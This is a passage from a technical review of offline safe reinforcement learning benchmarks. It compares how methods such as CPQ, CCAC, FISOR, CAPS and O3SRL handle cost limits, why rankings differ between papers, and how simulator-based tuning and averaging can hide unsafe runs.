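| VOCE | Raised cost for unfamiliar actions | 0.32 | 4.31 | 4 |
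| CDT | Sequence model with a cost target | 0.90 | 1.84 | 3 |
| Imitation | Copies safe trajectories only | 0.66 | 1.14 | 4 |
| CCAC | Raised cost for over-budget pairs | 0.91 | 0.39 | 9 |
| FISOR | Learns from logged actions only | 0.51 | 0.27 | 8 |

Only CCAC and FISOR were safe on average, and CCAC earned much more reward. VOCE's four safe policies all earned about zero reward or less. The table doesn't rank the families of remedy, because methods that raise predicted costs appear near both the top and the bottom. It also includes no method that relies mainly on an uncertainty bound, such as CAL or DRCORL.

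FISOR failed only on CarRun, where its cost was 2.37. Elsewhere in the same paper, its cost on that task is 0.00, also with the full log, so this failure is uncertain.

### The task behind CPQ's average

CPQ's average depends heavily on HalfCheetah, where its normalised cost was 97.81. With a limit of 10, that means the robot was speeding in 978 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. The standard deviation was only 0.21, so the cost was similarly high across runs. Without HalfCheetah, CPQ's average falls from 14.40 to 3.97, which is still about four times the limit.

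In its original paper, CPQ stayed within its cost limit on the same robot, but there the cost was joint torque and half of the data came from a policy trained to satisfy that limit. Here the cost came from speeding, and only 9.7% of the trajectories were safe. These differences may have made the task harder.

They can't be the whole explanation, because CPQ has also done well on the speeding version. Liu and colleagues measured a normalised cost of 0.74 for it on HalfCheetah, and *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.66. Both figures are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, but a policy that speeds in 978 steps would still score 28.5 on that scale. In the DRCORL comparison, CPQ scored 14.7 with a limit of 10. CPQ trains a separate policy for each limit, so the limit may have affected training as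 well as the score. None of these papers tests this or any other explanation.

### Smaller logs and missing safe drives

Two of Guo and colleagues' tests come closer to addressing unfamiliar states and actions. In the first, they trained the methods on smaller shares of the data for six tasks. With a quarter of the data, CCAC's average cost roughly doubled but stayed within the limit. FISOR's cost stayed at zero and its reward barely changed. For imitation of safe trajectories, the cost rose from 1.70 to 2.68.

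Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test. Most methods became safer with more data. The amount of data noticeably affected BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ, and affected CDT less.

Thinning a log makes rare actions rarer, but it may leave examples of every broad kind of behaviour. The second test removed all the low-cost trajectories. Guo and colleagues deleted every trajectory with a cost below 10, or below 20 for the speed-limited tasks, and then set the policies' cost limit at half that threshold, so no remaining trajectory met the limit.

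CCAC and FISOR were safe on all nine tasks, with average costs of 0.25 and 0.22. CCAC's reward was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.44 for FISOR. CPQ was safe on three tasks and COptiDICE on two. CDT was safe on none, although its average cost rose only from 1.84 to 2.41.

The successful methods could still learn from the safe parts of unsafe drives. CCAC's training also included small budgets, because its budgets shrink as a drive goes on, so a budget of 5 was new only at the start of a drive.

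In another test, the researchers doubled the budget halfway through an episode, a change that none of the recorded drives contain. CCAC made use of the larger budget and stayed within it.

These tests removed safe examples and left plenty of dangerous ones. A log from careful operators instead lacks dangerous examples, and CCAC did much worse on the accident-free logs used to test PROCO.

### CAPS and smaller cost limits

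CAPS (Chemingui et al., 2024) lets a user change the cost limit without retraining. It trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. At each step, both policies propose an action. CAPS adds the cost so far to each action's predicted future cost and rejects any action whose total exceeds the limit. It then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

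The cost critic predicts the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. Accelerating can therefore pass if the vehicle would still have time to slow down. If the limit is 10 and the predicted cost of accelerating is 5, the action passes when the cost so far is 4, for a total of 9, but fails when the cost so far is 6, for a total of 11.

The safety proof assumes that this cost critic is perfect, so its guarantee does not apply when the critic underestimates cost. With a perfect critic and an achievable limit κ, the expected cost is at most κ + Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε measures how much an action's random outcome can change the lowest achievable future cost. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.01, the expected cost could exceed the limit by up to 10.

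The better version of CAPS was safe on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks when scores were averaged over the benchmark's usual limits. CDT was safe on about half. CPQ was safe on 20, but nine of these were driving tasks where its reward was slightly below zero, so it had learned little useful driving.

Performance fell sharply at smaller limits. The first number in each row applies to Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and the second to Safety-Gymnasium.

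| Cost limits | Safe tasks out of 38, CAPS | Safe tasks out of 38, CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 25 |

Chemingui and colleagues also tried critics trained by fitted Q evaluation, which estimates the cost of each of the two policies separately. CAPS then became too cautious and earned little reward, which they attribute to errors in the estimates. But these critics also predict something different, the cost of following the reward-seeking policy for the rest of the episode. That cost could exceed the limit even if the estimate is correct.

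### How O3SRL sets the multiplier

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid separate cost evaluation altogether. Their method, O3SRL, runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the combined reward

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ).

Le and colleagues' earlier method needs four policy evaluations in every round to adjust λ. O3SRL instead uses a bandit algorithm called EXP3 to choose λ from a short list, usually five values between 0 and 5. A bandit algorithm uses the results of its past choices to learn which option to pick.

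Each round has three steps:

- EXP3 draws a value of λ according to its current probabilities.
- The offline algorithm makes ten updates to the policy using that λ, and supplies an estimate Ṽ of the policy's combined value.
- EXP3 multiplies the probability of that λ by exp(−ηṼ/P(λ)), where η is a step size and P(λ) is its current probability, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

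Values of λ that give a low combined value therefore become more likely. Suppose a policy has a reward of 50 and a cost of 30, and the cost limit is 10. Its combined value is 50 with λ = 0 and 50 − 5 × 20 = −50 with λ = 5, so EXP3 shifts towards λ = 5. If the cost falls to 4, the two values become 50 and 80, and EXP3 shifts back towards λ = 0.

This removes the separate evaluation step, but EXP3 still needs a value estimate, Ṽ, which the proof assumes is correct on average. If the offline algorithm underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, Ṽ is too high when λ is large, and EXP3 lowers the penalty when it should raise it.

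With a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was safe on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. CAPS and FISOR were each safe on six, CPQ on five, and CCAC on four. On seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL was safe on six, CAPS on five, and FISOR and CCAC on four each. FISOR's worst result was an average cost of about 180, or 18 times the limit, on PointCircle2.

Results across papers suggest that some methods hardly respond to the cost limit. With a limit of 5, COptiDICE's average normalised cost on the eight Bullet tasks was 8.80, which is an actual cost of 44. The same policies would score 2.57 if averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40. Liu and colleagues trained COptiDICE for those looser limits and measured 2.55, so tightening the limit apparently raised its normalised cost without making the policies much safer.

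### Rankings that change between papers

Guo and colleagues' comparison and the O3SRL comparison share six tasks. Both used a limit of 5, three training runs and 20 episodes per run. Averaging the published costs over those six tasks gives:

| Method | Guo and colleagues | Chemingui and colleagues (O3SRL) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 13.48 | 16.91 |
| COptiDICE | 8.30 | 8.69 |
| CDT | 2.29 | 2.47 |
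| Imitation of safe trajectories | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| CPQ | 2.60 | 0.70 |
| CCAC | 0.30 | 6.08 |

The first five rows agree fairly well, but CPQ and CCAC swap places. CCAC's average rose mainly because its cost went from 0.19 to 24.57 on CarRun and from 0.00 to 10.19 on BallCircle. The O3SRL comparison used the code released by CCAC's developers.

CPQ and CCAC both raise predicted costs. Methods that do this may be especially sensitive to training details, but two methods are too few to establish that.

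FISOR's results also vary. Zheng and colleagues reported that it stayed within the limit on all eight Bullet tasks. In the O3SRL tests, which used the same limit, its cost was 1.28 on BallRun and 2.52 on DroneRun.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports another inconsistent result for CPQ. CPQ's normalised cost on CarRun was 10.49, compared with 0.00 and 0.20 in the other two papers. The 2026 paper doesn't state the underlying cost limit, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

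Safe-DQL trains a diffusion policy with a penalty based on the larger of two critics' cost estimates. In its developers' tests, it was safe on all 12 tasks, with an average cost of 0.17 and an average reward of 0.49. Its safety guarantee assumes that at least one of the critics never underestimates the cost by more than a fixed amount.

In each of the four papers that introduced a method, the new method was safe on more tasks than any competitor. Developers usually understand their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the others, so results from other teams are especially useful.

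### What a violation doesn't reveal

A policy can break its cost limit because the cost was underestimated, the multiplier was badly set or the policy network fits its training targets poorly, and final scores don't show which. Liu and colleagues blame inaccurate cost estimates for the erratic results of CPQ and the Lagrangian methods, but they infer this from how the policies behaved.

Some violations have causes other than critic error. Policies trained to imitate safe trajectories use no cost critic, yet they exceeded the cost limit on five of Guo and colleagues' nine tasks and on seven of the eight tasks in the O3SRL comparison.

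Changing only the multiplier λ can also make a policy safe or unsafe. In the O3SRL paper, Chemingui and colleagues trained policies on DroneCircle with λ fixed at each of five values. The normalised cost was 18.18 at the lowest value and 0.00 at the two highest. The policy network also affects safety. As described earlier, FISOR's cost rose well above the limit when a simpler policy replaced its diffusion model.

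Publishing the critic's predicted cost next to the measured cost of the same policy would help separate these causes. The two would have to be on the same scale, with both totals discounted or both undiscounted.

### Rare failures within a safe average

A method's average cost can be under the limit even if one episode goes far over it. CCAC's cost on DroneCircle averaged 0.07 over 60 episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Since costs can't be negative, one episode must have accounted for nearly all of the total, at about four times the limit.

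A whole training run can fail in the same way. O3SRL's cost on DroneRun averaged 0.68 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so the standard deviation can be that large only if two policies had costs of about zero and the third had a cost of about 2, which is twice the permitted cost. The task still counts as safe because the average is below the limit.

This is consistent with a limit on average cost. But someone deploying a policy would normally use one trained network, and would want to know how likely it is to be a bad one. Three runs are too few to estimate that well. O3SRL's results on DroneRun still varied widely over six runs, with an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.67.

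A rare accident may also never occur in 60 episodes. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes has a 55% chance of completing 60 without a crash.

### Settings chosen by running policies

Unlike someone with only a log, researchers using a benchmark can try several settings and keep the safest. The O3SRL paper shows how much this may matter:

| Change to O3SRL | Task | Cost with standard setting | Cost after change |
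|---|---|---|---|
| Largest λ lowered from 5 to 2 | DroneCircle | 0.23 | 13.32 |
| Largest λ lowered from 5 to 2 | CarCircle | 0.11 | 8.07 |
| 100 policy updates per round instead of 10 | DroneCircle | 0.23 | 4.87 |
| Values of λ spaced evenly | DroneRun | 0.68 | 1.95 |

Chemingui and colleagues say they chose to use five values of λ after comparing simulated results for two, five and ten values, though the number made little difference to safety. They also use simulated results to justify the largest λ and the number of updates, which affected safety far more. They note that choosing a single fixed λ would typically require online validation data or test runs. The same difficulty applies to choosing these settings.

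Other methods share O3SRL's problem. The CAPS researchers compared versions with two, four and eight policies on the benchmark before choosing two for their main results. CDT needs a reward target for each task, and its developers set these by hand without explaining how, according to the CAPS paper. Guo and colleagues used between 100,000 and 300,000 training updates, depending on the task. CORSDICE's tuning, described earlier, also relied on running the policies.

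The comparisons still have some value despite these choices, because competing methods often receive similar treatment. But the published scores measure what a method can achieve when a simulator is available for tuning, and it could perform considerably worse without one.

### From simulators to real systems

All of these comparisons, including the driving tasks, took place in simulation. Liu and colleagues encourage other researchers to contribute real-world datasets, and Chemingui and colleagues list real applications as future work for O3SRL.

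Simulated logs have accurate cost labels, which real records may lack. Liu and colleagues imitated one kind of recording error by applying the benchmark's relabelling filter to up to 10% of trajectories. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's cost rose sharply and its reward fell. A critic trained on such data can underestimate danger even for actions that appear many times in the log.

CAL's advertising trial used a live system, but its learner received new data every week, so the trial didn't test purely offline learning.
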